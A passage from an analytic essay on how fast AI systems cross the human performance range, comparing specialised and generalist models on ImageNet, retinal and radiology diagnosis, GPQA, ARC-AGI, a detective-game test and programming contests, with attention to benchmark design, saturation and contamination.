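The contest also tested an odd mixture of skills. According to Ellis, Microsoft's researchers found that people mostly made mistakes over fine distinctions, such as between dog breeds, or because they didn't know a category existed. The software more often failed when a picture required context or abstract understanding. Much of the gap between the untrained five and Karpathy therefore came from knowledge of categories, and very little from eyesight. A system trained on 1.2 million labelled examples has a large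 advantage in that kind of knowledge.

This gives some support to Alexander's idea that the human range is narrow on tasks for which brains evolved. If people see about equally well, software may pass through the range of human performance quickly.

The test reached saturation soon afterwards. About 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. A 2016 system had an error rate of 3.3%, and when its developers examined the mistakes, they attributed only 43% of them to the system. The rest came from wrong labels, near-synonyms and pictures whose labelled subject was hard to pick out.

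People have nevertheless drawn a broader conclusion from this contest. Stanford University's annual AI Index stated in 2024 that AI had passed the human level at image classification in 2015, and Karlsson, in *No, AI is not Better Than Humans at Image Recognition*, traces that claim back to the ImageNet comparison. AIhub's *Image recognition accuracy* (2024) describes work led by David Mayo of MIT, which started from the observation that people still outperformed object-recognition models in practical use. Mayo's explanation was that nobody had controlled for how difficult the test images were. The three-year crossing on ImageNet should therefore not be generalised to vision as a whole.

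### AlexNet

Until 2012, most image-recognition systems relied on features that people had designed. Programmers wrote procedures to measure colour, texture or shape, and a learning algorithm then matched these measurements to categories. These partly hand-engineered systems performed poorly. Ellis describes a 2011 program of this type that had an error rate of 50% on problems where people given the same number of examples had an error rate of 13.7%. The program could measure small patches of an image but could not represent symmetry or whether one shape lay inside another.

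AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest, learned its features from the photographs. It was a convolutional neural network, which combines neighbouring pixels into small local patterns and then those patterns into larger ones. Training compares the network's output with the correct label and adjusts the settings at every stage to reduce the error. Nobody programs in features such as ears or wheels, but if ears help to separate dogs from cars, the network tends to develop something that responds to ears.

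In 2010 and 2011 every team in the contest mislabelled at least 25% of the images. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* notes that the same would have been true in 2012 without AlexNet, which mislabelled 16.4%. (The group's crossing page uses 15.3%, the score of a variant.) The winning error had fallen by only about two percentage points between 2010 and 2011, so AlexNet made roughly four years' progress at once. At the older methods' pace, getting from 19% to 5.1% would have taken about six years instead of the three that neural networks took, though it is crude to assume a steady pace from two contests.

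Systems with hand-designed features never reached the median untrained person in the ImageNet contest, so it provides crossing times only for neural networks. AlexNet was a single-task learner, or very close to one, and could only sort photographs into the contest's categories. Its advantages were a very large set of labelled examples and graphics chips fast enough to train a deep network on them. A specialised system can therefore cross a human range as quickly as generalists are said to, even on a task where it can't practise against itself.

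### Diabetic retinopathy

Medical images are harder to collect than ordinary photographs and need experts to label them, so transfer learning ought to be more useful for them. One of the most studied cases is diabetic retinopathy, in which high blood sugar damages the retina at the back of the eye. Specialists diagnose it from photographs of the retina.

Sensitivity and specificity measure a grader's accuracy. Sensitivity is the proportion of diseased eyes that the grader flags, and specificity is the proportion of healthy eyes that the grader passes. A grader can always raise one by letting the other fall; flagging every eye, for example, gives perfect sensitivity but zero specificity.

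Johnson's 2018 page for AI Impacts, *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, collected the results of earlier systems and averaged the scores of 14 ophthalmologists from several studies. The table adds Google's 2016 results at both settings its researchers tested.

| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| First algorithm, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| System of 2007 | 86.2% | 76.8% |
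| System of 2013 | 96.8% | 59.4% |
| Another team's system, 2016 | 93.8% | 72.2% |
| Google, high-sensitivity setting, 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| Google, high-specificity setting, 2016 | 90.3% | 98.1% |
| Average of 14 ophthalmologists | 82% | 95% |

Johnson concludes that AI took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the first and last dates on the page are 1996 and 2016, so 20 years is the safer figure. Even those 20 years cover only the top of the human range, since the 1996 algorithm was already close to the experts and nobody on Johnson's list tested novices. The systems in the table used different photographs, so small differences between them mean little. Still, the table shows no sign of steady improvement between 1996 and 2013, and Google's later system is far ahead of the rest.

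*Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* (Gulshan, Peng and colleagues, 2016) describes how Google built the system. The team collected 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India, and each received three to seven grades from a pool of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees. They then tested the system on 9,963 new American photographs and 1,748 from three French hospitals. The majority opinion of eight certified ophthalmologists served as the correct answer for the American set, and that of seven for the French set.

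Suppose 1,000 people are screened and 78 of them have disease serious enough to need a specialist, the same proportion as in the American set. At the high-specificity setting, the system would find about 70 of the 78 and send 18 healthy people for an unnecessary appointment. At the high-sensitivity setting, it would find 76 and send about 61 healthy people. The 2013 system would find 75 or 76 but send around 370 healthy people.

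Google's researchers started with a network that had already learned to classify ImageNet photographs, rather than one with random settings, and continued its training on images of retinas. They did this to save time, but they report that it "also improved performance". Presumably the network's early stages, which respond to edges, blobs and textures, are useful for finding burst blood vessels as well as for recognising dogs.

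Google's system was therefore a pretrained specialist, so the second premise of the argument is too sweeping. Deep Blue gained nothing from other tasks, but by 2016 a specialised medical system was already benefiting from transfer, so the history doesn't divide into a period of specialised systems without transfer and a later period of generalists with it. Transfer doesn't fully explain Google's result, because Google also had an unusually large set of expert grades and a far better network design than anything available in 1996.

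Later tests suggest that algorithms had passed through less of the range of human performance than the 2016 figures imply. Health Data Management's *Clinician-AI combination is best in diagnosing diabetic retinopathy* reports on a study in which an algorithm was significantly more accurate than general ophthalmologists but about level with retina specialists. When the specialists could see the algorithm's output, they did better than the algorithm alone. The study was small, with 10 ophthalmologists and 1,796 photographs, according to the American Academy of Ophthalmology.

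Performance also varied greatly between products. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* describes a trial of seven algorithms on 311,604 images from 23,724 American veterans. The algorithms' sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most did no better than human graders. A system that outperforms experts on photographs its developers chose can still do worse than experts in a different clinic.

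### Generalist models and radiologists

The clearest series of results for generalists comes from radiology, where the images are X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) collected 50 difficult cases, each with one definite diagnosis, chosen to separate experts from novices. Readers named the single most specific diagnosis for each image and got half a point for a partly correct answer. In November 2025, *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) added a newer model.

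| Reader | Tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Four certified radiologists | 2025 | 83% |
| Four radiology trainees | 2025 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | 1% |
| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 12% |
| o3 | August 2025 | 23% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | August 2025 | 29% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, web version | November 2025 | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high thinking, average of three runs | November 2025 | 57% |

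The best score rose by more than 20 percentage points in about three months. In the web version, Gemini 3 Pro led the trainees by only 3 points out of 50, but its three other runs were also above the trainees' average. The researchers keep the cases private, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the answers. In one case it correctly identified an inflamed appendix, where GPT-5 had gone back and forth between other bowel diseases and given the wrong diagnosis.

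More thinking time helped much less here than in chess. Datta and colleagues found little difference between GPT-5's reasoning settings, and even the lowest setting scored 25%. A model that has misread a scan probably can't reach the right diagnosis by reasoning further.

By July 2026 the same laboratory had released a second version with 200 cases. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* reports that readers now also had to rate their confidence. A confident right answer earned full points, a confident wrong one lost the same number, and "I don't know" scored zero. Radiologists scored 988.7 points out of 2,000, and Claude Fable 5, the best of 16 models, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro nearly matched the radiologists.

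The time generalists take to cross the human range on this task is therefore only partly known. They reached the average trainee in November 2025 and had still not reached the certified radiologists when tested eight months later. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 came out after that test and may have closed the gap. There is also no date for when generalists entered the human range, because nobody gave the cases to people without medical training.

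Generalists seem to do better on examinations. Morton reports in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam* that o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of eight models and that scores had risen sharply since June 2024. According to a summary by the consultancy OwnYourAI, Gemini 3 Pro later scored 85.3% on the same exam when it could see the images, above the 65% to 83% scored by newly certified radiologists. If the summary is accurate, a generalist has outscored new specialists on that exam. However, the text of an exam question can reveal a lot about the answer, and RadLE's cases have no accompanying text.

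Whether generalmodels beat specialised software depends heavily on the software. On the second version of RadLE, models trained specifically for medicine did much worse than the best general ones. Other comparisons favour specialised models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a radiology model, states that its earlier version scored 85.67% on a simulation of a British radiology exam, while every other model tested scored below 50%. But in an independent evaluation in 2025, reviewers found that version's draft reports acceptable in 65.4% of ratings, compared with 79.6% for reports by radiologists.

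The most recent comparison also favours specialised training. *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Hollon, 2026) describes Neuro-VL, a model trained on nearly a million brain-imaging studies from routine care. It outperformed both the leading general models and other medical models at diagnosing and locating abnormalities. Hollon attributes its lead over general models to their lack of access to private hospital scans. If that is right, general knowledge has not made up for the missing data.

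*ABRA* (2026) tests models on operating the software that radiologists use to view scans. When given the correct findings to enter, GPT-5.4 succeeded 98% of the time, but when it had to find and mark the abnormalities itself, it succeeded only 3% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 100% to 2%, and Gemini 3 Flash, the best at marking, from 90% to 25%. The test has no human baseline, so it can't show when models passed through the human range. But it suggests that a generalist's skill with software transfers to radiology almost intact, while finding a tumour still depends on having studied a great many scans.

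## Written tests and puzzles: SQuAD, GPQA and ARC-AGI

Much of the belief that AI now overtakes people within a year or two comes from a single chart. In *Dynabench* (2021), Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues plotted the best AI scores on several well-known benchmarks against estimates of human performance. Systems took many years to reach the human score on the older tests but only a few on the newer ones. In 2023 Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* added new language tests to the chart, and scientists and journalists have often cited the chart as evidence that progress is accelerating.

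To put different tests on one scale, the chart converts every result with the same formula:

scaled score = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

Contextual AI's chart rescales each test so that the human score is 0 and the starting score is −1. The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the test, so −1 represents the best computer system at the time of publication, not a human beginner. The time taken to rise from −1 to 0 is a crossing time only if that system performed like a human beginner. The scaling also hides the size of the initial gap, since a test that began 2 points below the human score and one that began 50 points below it both start at −1.

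The chart also mixes different kinds of system. A later version in the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) covers 1998 to 2024, beginning with tests of reading handwritten digits, recognising photographs and transcribing telephone calls, and ending with broad examinations for language models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes under a similar chart that the early entries are not general-purpose models. The slope of the lines therefore changes at the same time as the kind of system, the subject and the budget.

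The chart allows one possible comparison between specialised and general models, and it shows no advantage for the general ones. Systems fine-tuned for GLUE and SuperGLUE, two collections of language tasks, reached the human score on each within about a year. Researchers then wrote harder tests and began to give them to general models with only an instruction or a few worked examples. Contextual AI found that scores rose slightly less steeply on these tests than on the old ones. This is weak evidence that general models were slower, because the tests also became harder, and it doesn't support the claim that they were faster.

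### SQuAD and SuperGLUE

SQuAD, published in 2016, tests reading comprehension. The reader gets a Wikipedia passage and a question, and must mark the words in the passage that answer it. A second version added questions that the passage does not answer. SuperGLUE, from 2019, contains ten tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another or whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

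The systems that passed the human scores on these tests were pretrained language models that developers had fine-tuned on thousands of examples of the task. According to Kiela and colleagues, the creators of GLUE, SuperGLUE's predecessor, had described solving it as "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods". Better transfer learning methods then solved it within a year. This is good evidence that transfer helped, though these systems still specialised in one task at a time.

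Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, examined what passing the human score had meant (NLU stands for natural language understanding). The best systems outscored people on six of SuperGLUE's ten tasks and led by 8.3 percentage points on the first version of SQuAD. On the second version, people ranked only 30th. The researchers found that the comparisons were unfair in several ways:

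- People and systems answered different sets of questions. On most SuperGLUE tasks the human score came from 100 questions, which for one task was just 3% of the test.
- On the first version of SQuAD, the human score was one worker's answers marked against other workers' answers. If one person highlighted "1492" and the others "in 1492", the strict scoring method could count a correct answer as wrong.
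- Pay was sometimes very low. The workers who set the human score on one task, which involved reading news stories, earned an average of $3.60 an hour.
- Some official answers were wrong. One passage explains that shower gel is a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer to whether it is bad to wash your hair with it is yes.

The last problem can raise a system's score as well as lower people's scores. A system trained on thousands of answers from the same source may learn the habits of the people who wrote them, including their mistakes. A person who reads the shower gel passage carefully will get the question wrong.

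Crossing time is also hard to measure because each of these tests has only one human level, usually that of a hired online worker with a little practice. That worker was neither a beginner at reading English nor the best reader available, so the results show when systems passed one poorly measured point within the human range, but not when they entered or left it.

ChatGPT's scores allow an early comparison of a generalist model with specialised systems. Declerck and colleagues collected scores measured by other researchers, who gave ChatGPT no examples of the tasks.

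| SuperGLUE task | ChatGPT | People | Best specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering yes-or-no questions about a passage | 86.8 | 89.0 | 92.4 |
| Judging whether a writer is committed to a claim | 89.3 | 95.8 | 98.6 |
| Choosing the likelier cause or effect | 58.0 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 85.2 | 93.6 | 96.0 |
| Judging whether a word has the same meaning twice | 64.6 | 80.0 | 77.7 |

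ChatGPT scored below both the people and the specialised systems on all five tasks. Across a wider range of tasks, it did about 25% worse than specialised systems on average. So in 2023 a general-purpose pretrained model did worse than pretrained models with further training on the task, though it needed no such training.

The specialists' lead also depended heavily on the questions resembling those they had been trained on. Kiela and colleagues describe Adversarial NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, in which people try to write questions that fool a model and see its answers as they write. Systems that scored over 90% on ordinary tests of this kind scored no higher than 50% on its later rounds, where guessing would score about 33%. Other researchers misled question-answering systems by adding a single sentence to the passage.

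### From non-expert to expert on GPQA

The next tests drew on university subjects. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of them, from chemistry to law. Models came close to the practical maximum within a few years, and the leading ones now score above 90%. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions have errors in their official answers, so a model with perfect knowledge might score only about 94%.

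GPQA is better for measuring how quickly generalist models pass through the human range because its creators tested two groups of people. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes the test as 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Each has four options, so guessing would score 25%. Specialists wrote the questions so that a web search would not easily give the answer. Experts who had a PhD in the relevant field, or were studying for one, scored 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. Highly skilled people from outside the field scored 34%, although they could use the web and spent an average of over half an hour per question.

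Most published results come from a subset of 198 questions called GPQA Diamond. The table combines figures from the *International AI Safety Report*, from Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and from *GPQA Diamond* by the testing company Vals AI. The score for o3 comes from *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Date | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | June 2023 | 33% |
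| Claude 2 | July 2023 | 35% |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 47% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 49% |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 70% |
| o3 | December 2024 | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 95.5% |

Claude 2 is the first model in the table to score above the non-experts' 34%, and o1-preview is the first to score above the experts' 65%. Generalist models therefore took 14 months to go from the level of a capable non-expert to that of an expert.

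The start and end dates could both shift a little. With only 198 questions, chance can move a score by about three points either way, so Claude 2's one-point lead over the non-experts is too small to be meaningful. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 39% in the results published with the test. Counting it as the first model at non-expert level would lengthen the crossing to 18 months. The end date is less certain because Epoch AI lists o1-preview at 50% instead of 70%. If the lower figure is right, the safest end date is December 2024, when o3 scored well above the experts' adjusted 74%. The earliest start and latest end give a crossing of 21 months.

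The way GPQA Diamond's questions were chosen also skews the human scores. A question is included only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most of the non-experts did not, so the original experts look better than they are on those questions and the original non-experts look worse. Their scores on the full test are a fairer guide to human ability but apply to a different set of questions. OpenAI addressed the problem for experts by recruiting new ones with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions, and its *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 was the first model to beat them. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives an expert score of 69.7% on this subset, close to the score that the *International AI Safety Report* gives for o1-preview. Nobody seems to have tested new non-experts on the Diamond questions.

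A crossing time of 14 to 21 months is far shorter than those in chess or Go, but it covers much less of the human range. The lower group consisted of highly educated people with internet access. An ordinary adult would probably score little better than guessing, so the test can't measure the bottom of the range. Nobody looked for the best human either, whereas chess ratings identify the top player automatically. The closest comparison is with ImageNet, where specialised neural networks took three years to go from the level of untrained people to that of one trained person. General
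ist models were perhaps twice as fast on GPQA, though the start and end of the crossing are both quite uncertain.

The score in one respect understates what the models did. The human figure of 65% combines the results of biologists, physicists and chemists who each answered questions only in their own field, whereas a single model matched it across all three fields.

The original chart would have represented this test poorly. With 39% as the starting score and 65% as the human score, o3 would be at +0.87, which is its 22.7-point lead over the human score divided by the starting gap of 26 points. The non-experts, at 34%, would be at −1.19, below the bottom of the chart. GPT-4 had passed the non-experts before the test was published, so the line would show only the later part of the rise from non-expert to expert performance. Using the experts' adjusted score of 74% would lower o3 from +0.87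 to +0.39, although its performance would be unchanged.

The best score also rose unevenly, by 16 points in the 11 months from GPT-4 to GPT-4o and by 21 in the next four. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, part of the second jump came from o1-preview's long written reasoning. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute recorded 65.2% for GPT-5.1 in a run of about 2 minutes and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro in one of 70 minutes. The models differ in more than run time, but a recent generalist that answers quickly can still score about the same as the experts did in 2023.

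As with chess, how much of this jump came from transfer depends on whether the models learned to reason by training on other subjects or on questions like these. GPQA scores cannot show which. No specialised system has a record on the test to compare with either, because no one spent decades building a program for graduate science questions, as people did for chess.

GPQA is now saturated. Vals AI has stopped running it on new models, and on 1 September 2026 the top three models it had tested were within one percentage point of one another. GPT-6 Astra scored 96% the same month, barely higher than those three.

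### Puzzles that need no knowledge

A model might do well on GPQA because it has read a great deal of science. The puzzles in ARC-AGI remove most of that advantage. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids of coloured squares. In every pair, the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling in every enclosed area. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

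Leelawat and Griffin (2026), in *Watson & Holmes*, put human success on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, at 98%, compared with 76% for a preview of o3. That version appeared in 2019, so models still trailed people about five years later. Over the same period, models overtook the human scores on SuperGLUE, MMLU and GPQA, which all came out later or at about the same time. A test's age alone therefore doesn't determine how quickly models overtake people on it. A plausible explanation is that training on text helps much more with a chemistry question than with a puzzle about coloured squares.

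ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with harder puzzles and better measurement of human performance. Margondai and colleagues report that people succeeded on 62% of 13,405 attempts, with a median time of 2.2 minutes, and that essentially every puzzle was solved by someone. An average person therefore scores about 60%, while a group pooling its answers could score close to 100%. The best AI systems scored about 3% in early 2025 and were still well below the human average late that year. In 2026 the best AI scores passed 90%.

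Generalists thus went from almost nothing to well above the average person in under two years. We can't yet calculate a crossing time from this, because we have no score for the low end of the human range. Any adult who tries would presumably score far above 3%, so the models spent some of those two years reaching the human range. They must have taken less time, perhaps much less, to get from the level of a weak human solver to that of an average one.

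ARC-AGI also allows a comparison with systems built only for its puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* (2025) describes a network with 7 million adjustable settings that learned from grid puzzles and altered copies of them, without any pretraining on text. By the definitions used here, it was a single-task learner. For a while it kept up with general models thousands of times larger, scoring about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, ahead of several general models of that year, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

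Generalists have since scored far higher. That counts in favour of broad training, but the comparison is uneven because one researcher built the small network very cheaply, while the companies behind the large models could spend enormous amounts on training and on computation for each puzzle. A specialised system with a similar budget might have done much better than 8%, but nobody has had much reason to build one.

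ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with small interactive worlds whose rules the player has to discover by acting in them. The best model scored 0.5% at launch. In September the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setting and 99.9% in the other.

The difference comes from the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. These games take many moves, so a model has to keep track of what it has already tried. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which treats models from all companies alike. It scored 99.9% with a second harness that used OpenAI's features for managing the information in front of the model during a long task. The foundation treats the first score as the fair one for comparing models, but the second is better evidence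 of what Astra can do with the tools its developer provides.

Neither figure is simply wrong, but the gap of 37 points on a single day is larger than many of the yearly gains on other tests. If a crossing time is measured with one harness at the start and another at the end, the change of software could account for much of the apparent speed. Astra still counts as a generalist if the harness's features help with any long task, but the combination would have been partly specialised if engineers had designed those features around these games.

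### From fast saturation to fast crossing

Many people see AI saturate new tests quickly and infer that it crosses the human range quickly. Besides the chart's scaling, this inference has several weaknesses, and the most basic is how people choose tests.

Researchers get little or no use from a benchmark that models already pass or one on which they will score zero for decades, so test writers look for questions just beyond current systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) points out that test writers often select tasks on which current models struggle compared with people, which biases comparisons between the two. For Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions, the organisers did this explicitly by checking candidate questions against leading models before accepting them.

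Removing questions that an existing model can answer can make progress look rapid when there has been none. Suppose a model can answer half of 1,000 candidate questions, and the test's writers discard those 500 and publish the rest. The model scores 0% on the published test. A second company then releases a model that can also answer half of the original 1,000. If the two models' mistakes overlap only by chance, the new model will score about 50% on the published test, even though it is no better than the first.

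Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the effect is smaller in practice, but it always makes early progress look faster than it was. Choosing the questions on which the starting model is weakest also makes that model look worse than people.

The tests on the chart are famous ones that machines have passed, so they don't represent benchmarks in general. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) found that many new language tests quickly approached saturation, but that scores on other benchmarks rose continuously or stayed flat before a sudden jump. In 2023, when models were beating people on SuperGLUE, Declerck and colleagues noted that people still led by 8 points on XTREME, which tests language skills across dozens of languages.

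A benchmark can also be called "saturated" when models have not outperformed people on it. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and called one saturated when its results could no longer reliably separate the top models. They divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models by the margin of error and converted the result into an index between 0 and 1. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The index does not use human scores, and it can be high even when the top models all score poorly.

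Their results also give less support than one might expect to the idea that newer tests saturate faster. About 43% of tests under two years old had saturated, compared with 55% of those over five years old. Many young tests had therefore saturated quickly, but the figures don't measure how long each test took to saturate, so they cannot show that this time is getting shorter.

Once a test is on the web, its questions and answers can also end up in training data. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* says that in some cases developers accidentally trained models on the solutions to a benchmark, which gave the models high scores without the ability the test was supposed to measure. Such leaks would make a model seem to reach expert level earlier, and so shorten the crossing time.

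It is hard to say how much GPQA scores depend on models having already seen the questions. Epoch AI found that companies' own scores mostly agreed with its independent tests, so false reporting does not explain the results. But a model that had memorised the answers would do equally well in both. Margondai and colleagues cite an audit which found that the large majority of the Diamond questions were valid, but this does not show whether models had seen them.

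To measure the effect, Akhtar and colleagues compared public tests with private ones and found no clear difference in saturation. They concluded that keeping questions secret does not protect a test for long. But only 4 of their 60 tests were private, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Even without a leak, developers can train towards a test. A company that wants a high GPQA score can train its model on thousands of other graduate science questions. Akhtar and colleagues think that repeated work towards a fixed target is probably why older tests tend to be more saturated, although their data do not show the cause. Practising on similar questions can give a model a real skill, but less of that skill comes from transfer.

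### Tests that models had not seen

The best reply to these objections is that models also improve quickly on questions they are very unlikely to have seen. The best score on the private radiology cases, for example, rose by more than 20 points in about three months. Models have also improved quickly at contest mathematics, where organisers write new problems every year.

Leelawat and Griffin provide a third, a reasoning test based on the detective board game *Watson & Holmes*. A player reads the introduction to a case, visits locations one at a time to collect written clues, and answers questions about the crime after each visit. The publisher does not distribute the cases digitally, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training data. The game's designers wrote the cases to entertain people, so the test also avoids the problem of questions chosen because current models get them wrong.

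Answers to 37 questions from 11 cases were marked from 0 to 3, and players scored more if they solved a case early. Five computer science students from University College London provided the human baseline. They were paid a living wage, and the best player on each case was paid double, so they had more incentive to try hard than the workers who produced some of the SuperGLUE scores.

| Player | Released | Overall score |
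|---|---|---|
| Weakest student | – | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 1.10 |
| Average student | – | 1.43 |
| o1 | September 2024 | 1.66 |
| Best student | – | 1.80 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2.04 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.10 |

The researchers estimate that models rose from the lowest quarter of people to about the top 5% over nine months of 2025. Based on release dates, models took at least 11 months to go from passing the weakest student to passing the best. GPT-4o had already passed the weakest student in May 2024, and an earlier, untested model might have done so first. Either way, the speed is similar to that on GPQA, and there is little chance that the answers had leaked.

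The "top 5%" estimate is uncertain. The researchers tested only five students, so they had to assume that human scores follow a bell curve to estimate how the models would rank among people in general. Allowing for the small numbers of people and questions, they are 95% confident only that GPT-5 would beat at least 86% of people like these students. The best of five undergraduates is also far from the best detective-game player in the world. Another language model, GPT-4.1, marked the answers, although it agreed with human markers almost as often as they agreed with one another.

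About half of the improvement came from steady progress between successive models and the rest from a jump when reasoning models arrived, the same pattern as on GPQA. It seems very unlikely that any company trained its models to play this game, so some of their skill must have come from other material, which is transfer in the broad sense. That material could have been quite similar to the game, however, since any large collection of text contains plenty of detective stories. Both kinds of model did worse relative to people on longer cases, even though the longest had only about 4,000 words.

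Margondai and colleagues use evidence of this kind to give the most direct estimate of how fast generalist models improve. They conclude that where AI has passed an expert level, it has repeatedly taken one to two years to go from well below that level to at or above it. They give most weight to tests with outside marking, new questions or an independent audit, which in practice means GPQA and contest mathematics. They discount several more dramatic results, including one in which a Microsoft system diagnosed at least 80% of difficult published medical cases while doctors averaged 20%. That comparison was unfair, as SuperGLUE's was, because the doctors were generalists who could not look anything up or consult colleagues.

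The estimate agrees with the 14 to 21 months for GPQA, but "well below expert" is not a fixed human level. It could mean the level of a competent amateur on some tests and random guessing on others. The estimate also covers only tasks on which AI has already passed the experts. In OpenAI's GDPval, a set of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, professional judges rated the best 2025 model's work at least as good as an expert's in just under half of the cases. Tasks like these are left out of the average until a model passes the experts, however long that takes, so the average will tend to be too short.

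## Programming contests

Programming contests avoid several weaknesses of written tests. Organisers write new problems each time, a computer marks the answers by running them, and the human contestants are trying to win. The contest site Codeforces, which has more than 500,000 active users, rates people on one scale, from novices to the best in the world. Researchers have estimated ratings on that scale for both specialised and general models, so it should be possible to compare how long each kind took to cross the same part of the human range.

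### How a model gets a rating

In a typical contest, competitors get five to ten problems and about three hours. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi et al., 2022) gives an example called Backspace. Competitors must write a program that takes two strings of letters and decides whether someone typing the first string, but pressing backspace in place of some of its letters, could end up with the second. One input file may contain 100,000 such pairs, and the program has two seconds to process them all, so it can't try every combination. The contest site runs each submission on hidden tests and reports whether it passed. Competitors lose points for late or wrong submissions.

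Codeforces ratings work much like Elo ratings:

chance that A finishes above B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) ÷ 400))

To rate a model, researchers usually give it problems from past contests and work out where its score would have placed it among the human contestants. They then find the rating that best explains those placings. Problems also have ratings, from 800 for the easiest to 3500 for the hardest, based on how well people did on them.

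### AlphaCode and AlphaCode 2

DeepMind's AlphaCode was the first system to perform about as well as an ordinary competitor. It was a pretrained, specialised system that worked in four stages.

1. In pretraining, a language model with up to 41 billion adjustable settings learned to predict the text of 715 gigabytes of public computer code.
2. Fine-tuning continued its training on 13,328 contest problems, with people's correct and incorrect solutions labelled as such.
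3. For each new problem, the model wrote up to a million programs, half in Python and half in C++. The developers added random hints about method and difficulty so that the programs would differ.
4. The system ran these programs on the worked examples in the problem statement and discarded those that failed, about 99% of them. It grouped the rest by how they behaved on invented inputs and submitted one program from each of the largest groups, up to ten in all.

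On ten contests from December 2021, AlphaCode ranked on average in the top 54.3% of participants. Its estimated rating of 1238 was higher than those of 72% of people who had competed in the previous six months. AlphaCode did better on the second measure probably because strong competitors enter contests more often.

Li and colleagues also took a smaller version of AlphaCode, varied only its pretraining data, and fine-tuned each copy on contest problems. This kind of comparison is rare for record-breaking systems. The table gives the share of problems each copy solved with ten submissions, chosen from either 1,000 or 100,000 programs.

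| Pretraining data | From 1,000 programs | From 100,000 programs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.5% | 10.5% |
| Python code only | 5.8% | 15.5% |
| General text with some code | 9.7% | 21.2% |
| Code in many languages | 12.4% | 21.5% |

The model pretrained on code in many languages solved more problems by writing 1,000 programs per problem than the copy without pretraining did by writing 100,000. This is strong evidence of transfer, and even pretraining on general text helped nearly as much as code when the model could write many programs. However, the pretrained copies had more training in total, which may account for some of their lead. The copy pretrained only on Python was also fine-tuned only on Python and wrote its answers only in Python, so its lower score doesn't isolate the value of pretraining on other programming languages.

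AlphaCode 2 followed in December 2023. Google DeepMind replaced AlphaCode's code-trained model with Gemini Pro, a general language model, and fine-tuned it on about 15,000 contest problems (*AlphaCode 2 Technical Report*, 2023). Another copy of Gemini Pro scored the candidate programs. On 12 contests, AlphaCode 2 solved 43% of the problems, compared with 25% for AlphaCode, and did better than an estimated 85% of participants. It needed about 100 programs per problem to match what AlphaCode achieved with a million.

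The developers gave much of the credit to Gemini. If they were right, the specialised system improved greatly because the general model it was built on had improved, although better contest data also helped.

### Hand-built strategy against more training

OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (February 2025) compared general models with a system specialised for contests. The general models were GPT-4o, an ordinary language model, and o1-preview, o1 and o3, reasoning models that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. OpenAI built the specialised system, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. It gave o1 further reinforcement learning on programming problems, then designed a procedure for choosing among the resulting model's answers.

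| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 808 | 11th |
| o1-preview | 1258 | 62nd |
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, no selection procedure | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, discarding programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | 96th |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
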